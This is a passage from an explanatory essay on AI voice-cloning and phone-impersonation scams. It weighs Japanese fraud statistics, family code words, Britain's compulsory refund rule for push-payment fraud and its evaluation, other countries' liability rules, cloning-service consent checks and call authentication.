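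The same sum can be done for AI fraud. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If each spends one minute a week thinking about whether a call or message is fake, and an hour is worth $15, the yearly cost is:

260 million × (52 ÷ 60) hours × $15 = $3.4 billion

If vigilance took each adult about one minute a week, the time would be worth about $3.4 billion a year at $15 an hour, nearly four times the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025. At Social Security's rate of $23.47 an hour, it would be worth $5.3 billion. Even 16 seconds a week per adult, valued at $15 an hour, would equal the recorded losses.

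The comparison leaves out unreported losses. If victims report only 6.7 per cent of AI losses, the FTC's rate for larger frauds, the true total is about $13 billion, and a minute of vigilance a week would be worth the time if it prevented a quarter of that. The comparison also leaves out the frauds without AI that a careful person would avoid. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimate that Americans lost $68 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025 (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*). Surveys can greatly overstate losses, but if this estimate is right, preventing just 5 per cent of them would justify the same minute a week.

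The calculation also understates the cost of vigilance by leaving out genuine calls that people ignore. It compares that cost with all the losses, although vigilance would prevent only some of them. Training at UC San Diego Health cut clicks by about 12 per cent. A similar cut in recorded AI losses would save about $110 million, or one-thirtieth of the value of the time spent on vigilance.

Using averages at all is also a problem. People buy fire insurance although the premiums add up to more than the average loss, because a fire could ruin them. A retired couple might reasonably spend an hour a year to avoid a small chance of losing their savings, even if the same hour would be wasted for someone who has little to steal or whose bank would refund them.

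Herley wants experts to treat people's time as valuable and ask for it only when necessary, though he doesn't say that the advice is useless. Calling back meets that standard, unlike listening carefully to every call, because it takes no time until someone asks for money.

### Two decades of "it's me"

Japan tested public warnings against phone fraud long before criminals could clone a voice. In "it's me" fraud (*ore ore sagi*), a caller poses as a son or grandson who has had an accident or got into trouble at work and needs money. A bad line, a cold or crying can explain why his voice sounds different.

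Nakamura (2022), an official at Japan's National Police Agency, dates the fraud to about 2003. The police class it as "special fraud", along with related crimes such as phone calls demanding payment of invented bills. Victims of special fraud lost about ¥397 billion in the ten years to 2021.

| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8,693 | ¥36.4bn | ¥4.2m |
| 2014 | 13,392 | ¥56.6bn | ¥4.2m |
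| 2017 | 18,212 | ¥39.5bn | ¥2.2m |
| 2019 | 16,851 | ¥31.6bn | ¥1.9m |
| 2021 | 14,461 | ¥27.8bn | ¥1.9m |

Losses halved between 2014 and 2021, although there were slightly more cases in 2021 than in 2014. Criminals got less from each victim, but the number of cases should also have fallen if people had become better at recognising the calls. Limits on payments and questions from bank staff could have reduced the loss per victim, but so could a shift to other kinds of fraud, such as tricking people into handing over their bank cards.

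Most victims of the fraud were old. In Fukuoka in 2022, 77 per cent were 65 or over and 76 per cent were women, according to Fukuoka Prefectural Police (2023). The authorities publicised the fraud on television, in newspapers and over outdoor loudspeakers. Maruyama (2019), a police official, describes a 2019 government plan that urged families to stay in regular contact and promised tighter rules for the call-forwarding services that criminals used.

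Many victims of phone fraud in Japan had been warned about it or already knew how it worked. Aichi Prefectural Police (2022) surveyed 628 victims of special fraud and found that 92.5 per cent of those who had fallen for "it's me" fraud had already known how it worked. According to Kagoshima Prefecture, 84 per cent of 106 victims there had received warnings. Yamanashi Prefectural Police (2024) found that 80 per cent of 65 victims knew about phone fraud well, yet 77 per cent hadn't considered at all during the call that it might be fraud.

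Surveys of victims show that many people who know about a fraud still fail to recognise it when the phone rings. They can't show whether knowing about it helps, because that depends on how many people in the wider population also knew. If 98 per cent of all older people in Aichi knew how the fraud worked, those who didn't would have been about four times as likely to fall for it. If only 92.5 per cent knew, the same share as among victims, knowledge made no difference.

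Overconfidence may be part of the reason. Nagano Prefectural Police (2026) found that 90 per cent of 226 victims had believed nobody could fool them. But many people who never become victims believe the same. In an Osaka Prefecture survey of 1,000 residents aged 60 and over, 65 per cent thought they wouldn't fall victim, and only about 1 per cent had ever done so.

Phone fraudsters tried to stop people from thinking or asking for advice. Offenders told Ibaraki Prefecture that they made up to 200 calls a day and, once a victim was close to paying, stayed on the line until they had the money. They also listened to recordings of failed calls to improve their technique. They often won people's trust by giving them a real phone number and inviting them to check it. Advice to verify a caller can therefore backfire if people take the offer as proof and don't make the call.

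In a survey by Nara Prefectural Police (2023), 93 per cent of fraud victims had consulted nobody, whereas 44 per cent of people who escaped the fraud had talked to someone. However, those who escaped had all contacted the police before losing money, so they were probably more willing than most people to ask for help.

Banks eventually limited what a deceived customer could do. From about 2016, many blocked cash-machine transfers by customers aged 70 or over who hadn't made one for several years. They were trying to stop refund fraud, in which a caller posing as a local official offers to return some medical costs, then talks the victim through steps at a cash machine that actually send money to the caller. The block works even if the customer has forgotten warnings about the fraud, but blocked customers who suddenly need to make a legitimate transfer have to go to the counter.

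In Nara in 2022, refund fraudsters targeted people aged 65 to 69, just below the usual cut-off. They may have been working around the age limit, but medical and pension rules also change at around 65, so a call about a refund may be more believable at that age.

More recently, callers have turned to posing as police officers investigating the victim. National losses from special fraud reached a record of about ¥72 billion in 2024. In Hyogo they rose from about ¥3.3 billion to ¥8.6 billion in 2025. Losses there through online banking, where limits on cash machines don't help, increased sharply. Hyogo Prefectural Police also report that the share of working-age victims rose steeply. In Shimane, where police impersonation was common, only 23 per cent of victims in 2025 were elderly, according to Shimane Prefectural Police (2026). Two decades of warnings about callers posing as sons had given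 younger people little reason to expect calls from people posing as police.

Awareness still helped some people, and Hyogo police recorded more cases in which the target saw through the fraud. But police in Nagano now also tell residents to install an app that blocks suspicious calls, so that residents have fewer calls to judge.

### Would a family code word work?

Using a family code word takes less effort than constant suspicion, because the caller either knows it or doesn't. The FBI recommended one in December 2024. Sharon Brightwell's family also recommends one, as does Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices and persuasion, in Arshad's article.

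There is no reliable figure for how many families have a plan for phone fraud, but a survey of 65 victims in Yamanashi gives a rough idea. Of these, 51 per cent had never discussed phone fraud with their families, and another 31 per cent had discussed it without agreeing on any precautions. Families in general may be better prepared, since those with a plan should be less likely to become victims.

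There also seems to be no study of whether people remember to ask for the word when they are frightened. Such a study would be hard to run ethically, because the researchers would have to convince someone that a relative was in danger.

Arshad tells the story of Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian who got a call from a man claiming that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying for help, but the voice soon cut off. He then ordered Del Mastro not to speak and kept her following instructions for five hours, during which she wired $5,400 to Mexico. She called her daughter, who had been at work, only after failing to find her at the place where the kidnappers had promised to release her.

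A code word might have saved her, but she would have had to demand it from a man who was threatening her child, and decide whether to hang up if he refused. Families who choose a code word should therefore also agree on what to do when a caller won't give it.

One case can't show how often code words fail, because people who ask the right question and hang up rarely make the news. Japan Post Bank has published four examples in which a simple reply ended a call from someone posing as a police officer. One woman said she would ask her local policeman about the story, and the caller hung up. The bank chose these examples because they ended well, so they can't show how often such replies work either.

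A code word at least takes little time. A household that spends 20 minutes choosing one and uses it for ten years spends two minutes a year on it. Distress scams cost the average American household the equivalent of eight minutes a year by the higher of the earlier estimates, so a code word would be worthwhile if it prevented a quarter of those losses. If the lower estimate is right, it would have to prevent nearly all of them.

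The main limitation of a secret word is that it covers only people who have agreed on it in advance. A family cannot arrange one with every bank clerk or police officer who might phone.

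## Who should bear the loss, and does making banks pay reduce fraud?

Some people will forget the family code word, or never agree on one, and send the money. Somebody then has to bear the loss, and whoever does has a reason to prevent the next one. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, built a theory of accident law on that incentive in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to make this total as small as possible:

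total cost = harm from accidents + cost of preventing them + cost of settling who pays

Suppose a £30 precaution would prevent £100 of expected harm. A party that has to pay for the harm will take the precaution, but will sensibly refuse one that costs £150. Officials can therefore make the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, the least-cost avoider, pay for it without knowing which precautions exist. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this into a practical test of who is best placed to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it and to act on that comparison.

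There may be no single least-cost avoider in a distress scam, because each party sees a different part of the fraud. The customer seems well placed to stop it, since calling back takes little effort and the bank never hears the scammer, but the Japanese surveys showed that even people who know about the fraud can fail to recognise it in time. Her bank can see that she is sending £9,000 to someone she has never paid before. The receiving bank can see that a newly opened account is taking payments from strangers and emptying within minutes.

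Splitting the loss gives several parties a reason to act, but it weakens each one's incentive. If a bank spent £60 to prevent £100 of losses, the net saving would be £40. But a bank that owes only half the loss would save just £50 itself, so it wouldn't spend the £60.

### Would refunds make customers careless?

Economists use the term "moral hazard" when people take less care because someone else will pay for the harm. Herley's reasoning about security advice can be adapted to refunds. Taking care pays for the customer only if:

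cost of taking care < reduction in the chance of loss × loss the customer would bear

Suppose a call-back takes £1 worth of the customer's time and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £5,000. If the customer would bear the whole loss, the call saves them £5 on average and is worth making. If the bank would refund all but £100, the call saves the customer only 10p, although it still prevents an expected loss of £5. Refunds could also encourage people to falsely claim to be victims, which banks call first-party fraud.

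A woman who believes her grandson is in jail probably isn't considering whether her bank will refund her. The objection that refunds make customers less careful is more plausible for a shopper looking at a suspiciously cheap laptop, who has time to think and might take the risk if the bank will cover the loss. Purchase scams like this made up about 69 per cent of British authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

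### Who was right about the cash machine?

Banks and customers had a similar argument decades ago over cash-machine withdrawals that customers denied making. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge computer scientist who led the 2012 study of cybercrime costs, compared the British and American rules in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). An American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible without access to its computers.

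John Munden, a Cambridgeshire policeman, complained to Halifax, then a building society, about six withdrawals from his account. Halifax insisted that its systems were secure, and in 1994 a court convicted Munden of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after Halifax refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems.

According to Anderson, British banks became careless because they could blame their customers, and an epidemic of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. American customers had more opportunity to lie about withdrawals, but that evidently didn't outweigh the benefit of giving banks a reason to fix their systems.

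Anderson compared only a few countries and couldn't hold their other differences constant, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also covers an easier case than APP fraud, because a customer could do nothing about a flaw in the bank's computers, whereas the victim of a distress scam makes the payment personally. But it shows how much the burden of proof matters, since a right to a refund is worth little if the bank holds all the evidence and also decides the claim.

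### Britain makes both banks pay

Before October 2024, most large British banks followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while most other firms refunded 17 per cent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

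On 7 October 2024 it became compulsory to refund scam victims for most domestic transfers by individuals, very small businesses and small charities. The sending bank must normally refund the victim within five business days, and the receiving bank must reimburse it for half. The rule caps the compulsory refund at £85,000 per claim and lets the sending bank deduct an excess of up to £100. A victim who transfers £5,000 to a scammer therefore gets back at least £4,900, but one who transfers £100,000 could lose £15,000 or more.

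A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent. Frontier Economics lists four things that banks can expect of customers:

- They take account of clear warnings about the payment.
- They report the fraud promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment.
- They answer reasonable questions about the claim.
- They report the fraud to the police if asked, or let the bank do it.

The bank can't apply this caution test or the excess to a vulnerable customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

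The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the rule for most of these transfers, originally planned a cap of £415,000. Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* says the PSR lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The lower cap seems to have mattered less than the regulator expected. In the first year, firms in Frontier's sample received only 108 refundable claims above £85,000. Under the original cap, victims would have recovered another £4.9 million, whereas the PSR had predicted £30 million a year. The £4.9 million figure could grow, because victims of investment fraud often take more than a year to realise they have been defrauded.

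The British rule doesn't cover cash, cards, payments abroad, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts. Sharon Brightwell handed over cash, and Deborah Del Mastro wired $5,400 to Mexico, so neither would have had a right to a refund under the rule.

### Did fraud fall?

The PSR commissioned the economics consultancy Frontier to evaluate the rule. Frontier collected monthly data from 23 payment firms covering 95 per cent of the market for Faster Payments, Britain's main system for near-instant transfers. It also surveyed firms and conducted 25 interviews.

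Frontier compared scams from April to December 2023 with scams from October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the months in between because firms had seen the final rules in December 2023 and might have been preparing. It adjusted for a yearly summer peak in fraud and counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that older scams wouldn't look more common just because victims had more time to report them.

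By this measure, annual losses were about 21 per cent (£73 million) lower after the rule took effect. There were about 34,800 fewer scams a year. For every £1 million that people sent, scammers took £116 instead of £181.

Frontier had no control group because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its £73 million estimate assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. Frontier thinks fraud would probably have grown, which would make the true effect larger. But other changes could explain part of the fall. More firms had begun checking recipients' names, and in the same month as the refund rule, a separate law gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments.

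The best evidence that the rule reduced fraud comes from differences between firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. This is what we would expect if the rule worked, because firms that handled a lot of stolen money faced the largest new bills. However, a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved even without the rule. The interviews strengthen the case that the rule helped. At one firm outside the old code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the potential refund bill, and the firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

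UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, objected that APP fraud rose 19 per cent in 2025. It counts fraud when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim makes the payment. Investment scams can take 18 months on average to come to light, so many claims that banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule. Frontier found that the two sets of figures broadly agreed once it used claim dates and left out investment scams.

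That explanation will become less convincing if the figures keep rising. Business Quarter reports that APP losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. More of these claims must concern payments made under the new rule. UK Finance's figures also cover businesses and payments abroad, so they don't show that the rule has failed. But Frontier's results are evidence of a fall only in scams that victims reported quickly during the rule's first year, and that fall may not have lasted.

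### Was it worth the cost?

Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. It counts the whole fall in fraud as a benefit of the rule. The table adds items that are harder to attribute. The last two rows also include an estimate the PSR made before the rule began, which is not part of Frontier's total.

| Effect per year | £ million |
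|---|---|
| Fall in fraud | +73 |
| Firms' added costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Frontier's main estimate** | **+17 to +29** |
| Similar fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Growth in scams involving payments abroad | −39 |
| **Frontier's wider estimate** | **−4 to +8** |
| Delays and inconvenience for customers | −6 to −25 |
| **Total with inconvenience** | **−29 to +2** |

The £39 million figure is correct only if the rule caused the entire increase in international scams, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most people Frontier consulted thought criminals had moved at least some of their activity to payments outside the rule, but nobody knows how much. The consumer group Which? (2026) also pointed to a sharp increase in fraud involving transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either.

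Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million over the same period. They had been growing since spring 2023, before the PSR settled the final rules, so displacement can't explain all of the increase. Frontier's fraud total already includes many of these scams, so subtracting the increase would count it twice.

Financially, the rule may therefore have done little better than break even in its first year. But the table excludes distress and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented. In a PSR survey, 85 per cent of victims reported lasting effects, and nearly half said they trusted other people less. If those answers are typical, about 29,600 fewer people a year suffer lasting effects, a benefit that could easily justify a small financial loss.

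The evaluation also puts the benefit to customers at £73 million a year, a different sum that happens to have the same total.

| £ million a year | Fall in fraud | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided losses that customers would have borne | 34 | 34 |
| Avoided losses that firms would have refunded | 39 | – |
| Higher refunds for remaining victims | – | 39 |
| Total | 73 | 73 |

Adding the two totals would count the same £34 million twice. The estimated benefit to customers is also slightly too high, because Frontier calculated the higher refunds as if fraud had stayed at its 2023 level, although the other part of the sum depends on fraud having fallen. Correcting this would reduce the total by about £8 million.

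The £39 million in higher refunds is a transfer from firms to customers, so it isn't a gain for society as a whole. Firms refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud, so total refunds didn't rise. But the cost varied between firms, and at one of them refunds rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of revenue.

### Did customers become careless?

Frontier found no evidence that customers had become careless, but it had no good way to measure care. It relied mainly on the share of claims that firms rejected under the caution test, which was about 3 per cent. That share fell to 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (PSR, 2026).

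The test applies only to gross negligence, and some firms said the standard was so hard to meet that they never used it. When firms did reject claims, the most common reason was that the customer hadn't answered their questions afterwards, which doesn't show how carefully the customer made the payment. A shopper who took a chance on a cheap laptop because the bank might refund it would probably pass the test.

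Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that the rule made many people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule, and people can't easily rely on a refund right they have never heard of. The first year is therefore a weak test of moral hazard, which could grow as more people learn about the rule.

There is also little sign of people lying to get refunds. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value as first-party fraud. Some firms suspected more fraud than they could prove, but even several times that amount would be a small share of claims.

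### 65, 88 or 97 per cent?

Officials have published three very different figures for the share of losses that firms refund under the same rule, each calculated with a different denominator.

| Share refunded | Refunds divided by |
|---|---|
| 65% | All confirmed APP scam losses that customers claimed, including many that the rule doesn't cover |
| 88% | The full value of claims that firms accepted at least in part |
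| 97% | "Claims in-scope of the policy", with no published calculation |

The 65 per cent is Frontier's figure for January to September 2025, up from 54 per cent before the rule. Its denominator includes money that firms withheld because of the excess, the cap or the caution test. For many firms, the denominator also includes cryptocurrency payments and transfers between a customer's own accounts. Frontier's figure is the best of the three for judging what changed, because Frontier could calculate it on a similar basis before and after October 2024.

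The PSR's 88 per cent leaves out every claim that a firm rejected entirely. If a bank wrongly rejects a claim, the victim's loss is left out of the denominator and the refund rate goes up. The two figures are compatible if firms reject claims worth about a quarter of the money. In PSR (2025), the regulator compared its 88 per cent with an earlier rate of 66 per cent, which makes the improvement look twice as large as Frontier's 11 percentage points. The regulator warns in its notes that figures from before and after the rule aren't directly comparable.

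The PSR's announcement of Frontier's findings gives the 97 per cent figure without explaining it. The figure may leave out the excess and amounts above the cap, since firms don't have to refund either. Frontier's data make that plausible. If firms deducted £100 from six in ten of the roughly 157,000 claims they refunded, leaving out those deductions and the unpaid amounts above the cap would raise the 88 per cent figure to about 95. On that reading, the 97 per cent measures how well firms comply with the rule once they have accepted a claim, not the share of their losses that victims recover.

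### Who still loses?

A victim's chance of a refund still depends heavily on the bank. Firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of their customers' APP losses. Every member of the old code refunded at least 48 per cent, and no other firm refunded more than 45 per cent. Some of this variation arises because firms record claims differently, and a firm whose customers often buy cryptocurrency will have more losses that the rule doesn't cover.

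But firms also judge similar cases differently. One rejected 28 per cent of claims by value under the caution test, while most large firms rejected less than 1 per cent or didn't use the test. Five firms dismissed a fifth of claims by value as civil disputes, meaning disagreements with a genuine seller, while others dismissed 2 per cent or less.

The share of claims in which a firm identified the victim as vulnerable ranged from 2 to 38 per cent across firms. Differences between their customers probably don't explain all of that gap. A firm that fails to recognise vulnerability can deduct the excess and apply the caution test, so it saves money by overlooking the people the exemption is meant to protect. Customers can appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they have to know that and have the energy for another dispute. One person told Frontier that a bank had treated a victim worse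 than the criminal had.

In the PSR's survey, 49 per cent of the 506 recent victims hadn't tried to get their money back. Automatic refunds would help victims who don't know about the rule, but only if the bank knows about the fraud.

The added checks also affect some customers more than others. One firm told Frontier that it focused on customers who were "not very tech savvy, the elderly with a lot of balance". This spares other customers needless questions, but it also delays older people who have never been deceived.

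In another case, a frozen account caused serious trouble for a victim who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking. Firms didn't give Frontier comparable figures on how many genuine payments they delayed, so nobody can say how many honest customers this affects or how often.

The PSR plans to address some of the inconsistency. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026, including possible guidance on the caution test and civil disputes, and a decision for May 2027.

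### Should phone companies and online platforms pay too?

The British rule makes payment firms cover the whole refund, although many frauds begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58 per cent of APP cases started on online platforms and 16 per cent on telecoms networks, and each accounted for a third of the money lost. By Calabresi's test, a platform that can remove a fraudulent advertisement before thousands of people see it may be able to prevent fraud more cheaply than the banks, which have to examine each payment.

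UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention. That would save its members money, but their interest doesn't determine whether the argument is sound. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) also calls for the largest platforms to face the strongest prevention duties. British law already requires platforms to act against fraud, but Ramsey reports that enforcement of the rules on fraudulent advertising won't begin until at least 2027.

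The company whose service a fraud starts on isn't necessarily the one that could have stopped it most cheaply. A phone company may be able to spot a false caller number, but when a scammer calls from an ordinary number, it can't tell from the number that the voice is cloned. If it had to refund losses from every scam call, it could end up blocking genuine callers too. A narrower rule, roughly like Singapore's, would make it pay only when it failed to take a specified precaution.

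### What other countries do

Seers reported for Reuters that, in June 2026, Britain was still the only country to require refunds for APP fraud. The table compares the position of someone tricked into making a bank transfer.

| | Can the victim get a refund? | Do telecoms companies share liability? | Do online platforms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually, up to £85,000 | No | No |
| EU, rules now in force | No general right | No | No |
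| EU, agreed reform | If the scammer posed as the victim's bank | Duties to help prevent fraud | Yes, towards banks, if they ignored a report |
| Australia | If a firm broke its duties | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Not under its shared liability scheme | Only for some phishing losses | No |
| US | No general right | No | No |

In the European Union, banks must generally refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but not those the customer was tricked into making. In November 2025, negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would require a refund when a criminal impersonates the customer's own bank. The bank could recover the refund from a platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and left it up. Customers tricked by someone posing as a grandson would have no such right to a refund, so the reform would do little for victims of distress scams. The new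 rules apply only after a transition period.

The EU can also penalise platforms under separate laws. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Such pressure may prevent some fraud, but it doesn't reimburse victims.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, comes closest to making all the parties share the loss. It allows the government to require banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Firms that breach these duties can be fined heavily and may have to compensate victims. This gives more of the possible least-cost avoiders a reason to act than the British rule does. But victims have a claim only if a firm failed in its duties, and the firm will usually hold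 the evidence. Unless firms have to show what they did, Australian victims could be in John Munden's position.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns phishing losses in a fixed order. The bank pays if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed to filter scam text messages properly, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. These duties are easy to check, which makes claims cheaper to settle, but the framework gives firms little reason to do more than it requires. It covers only certain unauthorised payments, so it does not compensate people who make a transfer themselves after hearing a cloned voice.

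American law has a similar gap. The rules that protected cash-machine customers still apply to electronic transfers the customer didn't authorise. If a scammer tricks a woman into reading out a security code and uses it to empty her account, her bank must generally refund her, but it usually doesn't have to if he persuades her to send the money herself. She is deceived in both cases, and the bank might be able to stop either payment.

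Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, has required its members to refund victims of some impostor scams since 2023, but it sets the terms itself. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a bill Democrats introduced in 2024, would have extended legal protection to payments that customers were tricked into making and split the cost between the customer's bank and the recipient's bank.

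### Tax relief for victims

American victims can also owe tax on money that criminals stole. Withdrawals from most retirement accounts count as income, so someone who takes out $100,000 to pay a scammer could owe $22,000 if the whole withdrawal is taxed at 22 per cent. Before 2018, victims could often deduct theft losses from their taxable income. Congress then suspended the deduction for most personal thefts and made the restriction permanent in 2025.

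People who lose money in a transaction they entered for profit may still be able to deduct the loss. In a March 2025 memorandum, lawyers at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, concluded that the victim of an investment scam could claim the deduction, but that victims of a romance scam and a fake kidnapping could not. Steve Beauchamp, who lost his retirement savings after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk promote an investment, might therefore qualify. Brightwell, who thought she was paying her daughter's bail, probably wouldn't. The distinction makes some sense in a tax system that separates investments from personal spending, but it denies relief to people who were trying to rescue a relative.

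The proposed Tax Relief for Victims of Crimes, Scams, and Disasters Act would restore the wider deduction. It would help some people with large losses but might save Brightwell nothing. Under the old limits, a person with an income of $50,000 couldn't deduct the first $5,100 of a theft, so she could deduct only $9,900 of a $15,000 loss. A single taxpayer can instead take a standard deduction of more than $15,000, so the theft deduction would save her money only if her other deductible expenses brought the total above the standard deduction.

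Even a victim who deducts the full loss recovers only the tax on the stolen money, and a victim with a low income recovers less of the same loss than one with a high income. Other taxpayers cover the recovered amount, although they could not have stopped the call or the payment, and the companies that could have done so pay nothing extra.

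## Can the call, the clone or the payment be stopped before anyone has to judge it?

Refunds and tax relief come after the money has gone. Before then, a distress scam passes through several stages, and someone other than the victim could stop it at each one. In Sharon Brightwell's case, the maker of any cloning tool, the phone company and the bank each had a chance to do so. Software on her phone could also have detected the fake lawyer's demand for secret bail money, and the driver who collected the box of cash, or his employer, could have asked what was in it.

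None of these checks requires the victim to recognise a fake voice. But companies pass their cost on to customers, and checks that stop criminals usually stop some honest people too.

### Who may clone a voice?

In 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, examined six commercial cloning services. Four of them lacked basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

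NBC Miami reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked customers only to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing an old one from a computer. Descript made customers record a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service, and a criminal who had done that would have little reason to use Descript.

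A tick box costs the company almost nothing and won't stop anyone already planning a fraud. A spoken statement takes an honest customer perhaps a minute. But it would shut out people who have lost their voice to illness and want to rebuild it from old recordings, unless the company checked their cases by hand.

Some companies say they do more. Biometric Update's *Hi mom its me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection* lists safeguards that ElevenLabs said it already used, including a spoken test for customers and a block on cloning the voices of hundreds of public figures. The block might stop someone from cloning a president's voice, but no list could cover every relative a scammer might imitate. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Consumer Reports test, so it is unclear whether the four laxer companies have become stricter. Criminals can also download open-source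 cloning programs and run them on their own computers, where no company can ask for consent.

The proposed NO FAKES Act of 2026 would prohibit creating or hosting an AI replica of someone's voice or likeness in the United States without their consent. Producers of such replicas would be liable, as would platforms that knowingly host them. Senate Aging Committee staff recommend the bill. They point out that no federal law specifically bans making a voice clone for fraud, so prosecutors must rely on the older wire fraud law.

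That gap probably matters little in a distress scam. Someone who phones a mother and invents an arrest is already committing a serious crime, and a further offence is unlikely to deter him. No platform hosts a clone played during a call, either. The bill could do more if courts treated a cloning company as a producer of the replicas its customers make, because the company can be found and can pay damages. Brightwell's daughter could then sue over the use of her voice. Whether Brightwell could recover her $15,000 is less clear, because nobody copied her own voice.

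### Marks that don't survive a phone call

A cloning company can also mark its output so that others can identify it later. A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound that people can't hear but matching software can find. A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file, showing which tool made it and when. Either could help a school or newspaper that has to judge a recording and can get the original file.

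Labels and watermarks do little for someone who answers the phone. The scammer plays the sound into the call, so the file and its label never leave the scammer's computer. A watermark is part of the sound, but phone networks compress speech and discard much of the detail, which can damage the watermark. Even if it survived, the victim's phone would need the right software to detect it.

Criminals can choose a tool that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a voice is real. A network that blocked every watermarked call would also cut off people who lost their voice to illness and now speak through a clone of it.

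### What a signed call proves

A phone displays whatever number the caller's side sends, and criminals can send a false one, which is called spoofing. Some callers have good reason to show a different number from the line they are using, as when a hospital shows its main number for every doctor. A system to stop spoofing therefore has to check whether callers are entitled to the number they show.

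American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, requires on internet-based phone networks. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The caller's phone company attaches a digitally signed record containing the number, the company's name and a grade of A, B or C.
2. The record travels with the call through any companies in between.
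3. The recipient's company uses a public key to check the signature, and can take the result into account when it decides whether to block or label the call.

An A means that the company knows the customer and knows that the customer is allowed to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows neither. Even an A isn't evidence that the customer is honest, because a scammer can rent a number legally.

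Many calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), from a company that sells call-authentication software, reports that 54.8 per cent of calls were signed, the highest share the company has recorded. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't work on older networks, which small companies are replacing slowly. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85 per cent of calls between the largest US carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones.

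The grades are somewhat informative. In TransNexus' data, 1.6 per cent of A-grade calls were robocalls (automated mass calls), compared with 7.8 per cent of C-grade calls. But A grades are so common that, by the same figures, about 39 per cent of graded robocalls had one. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 per cent of all the calls they signed. These figures don't measure how well the system stops distress scams, which often involve a live caller.

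In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to block unauthenticated calls. Today that would block about 45 of every 100 calls. Even if a fifth of those were robocalls, 36 would be genuine. The FCC would also require companies along the route to sign any unsigned call they receive. That should keep many genuine calls from being blocked, but a company in the middle often knows nothing about the caller. Small carriers would probably have the most work to do, and their customers would lose the most calls if the carriers didn't do it.

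The FCC can also disconnect phone companies. In November 2026 it cut off eight that hadn't answered requests to trace illegal calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Other companies had two days to stop accepting their traffic, which left any honest customers of the eight little time to find a new supplier. Six days later the FCC barred three Chinese carriers from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). It is too early to measure the effect of either decision.

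### Why not block foreign calls that show a local number?

Calls from abroad that display a local number are an obvious target for regulators. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025) proposed labeling foreign calls and banning them from displaying false US numbers, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. It also proposed showing people a verified caller name.

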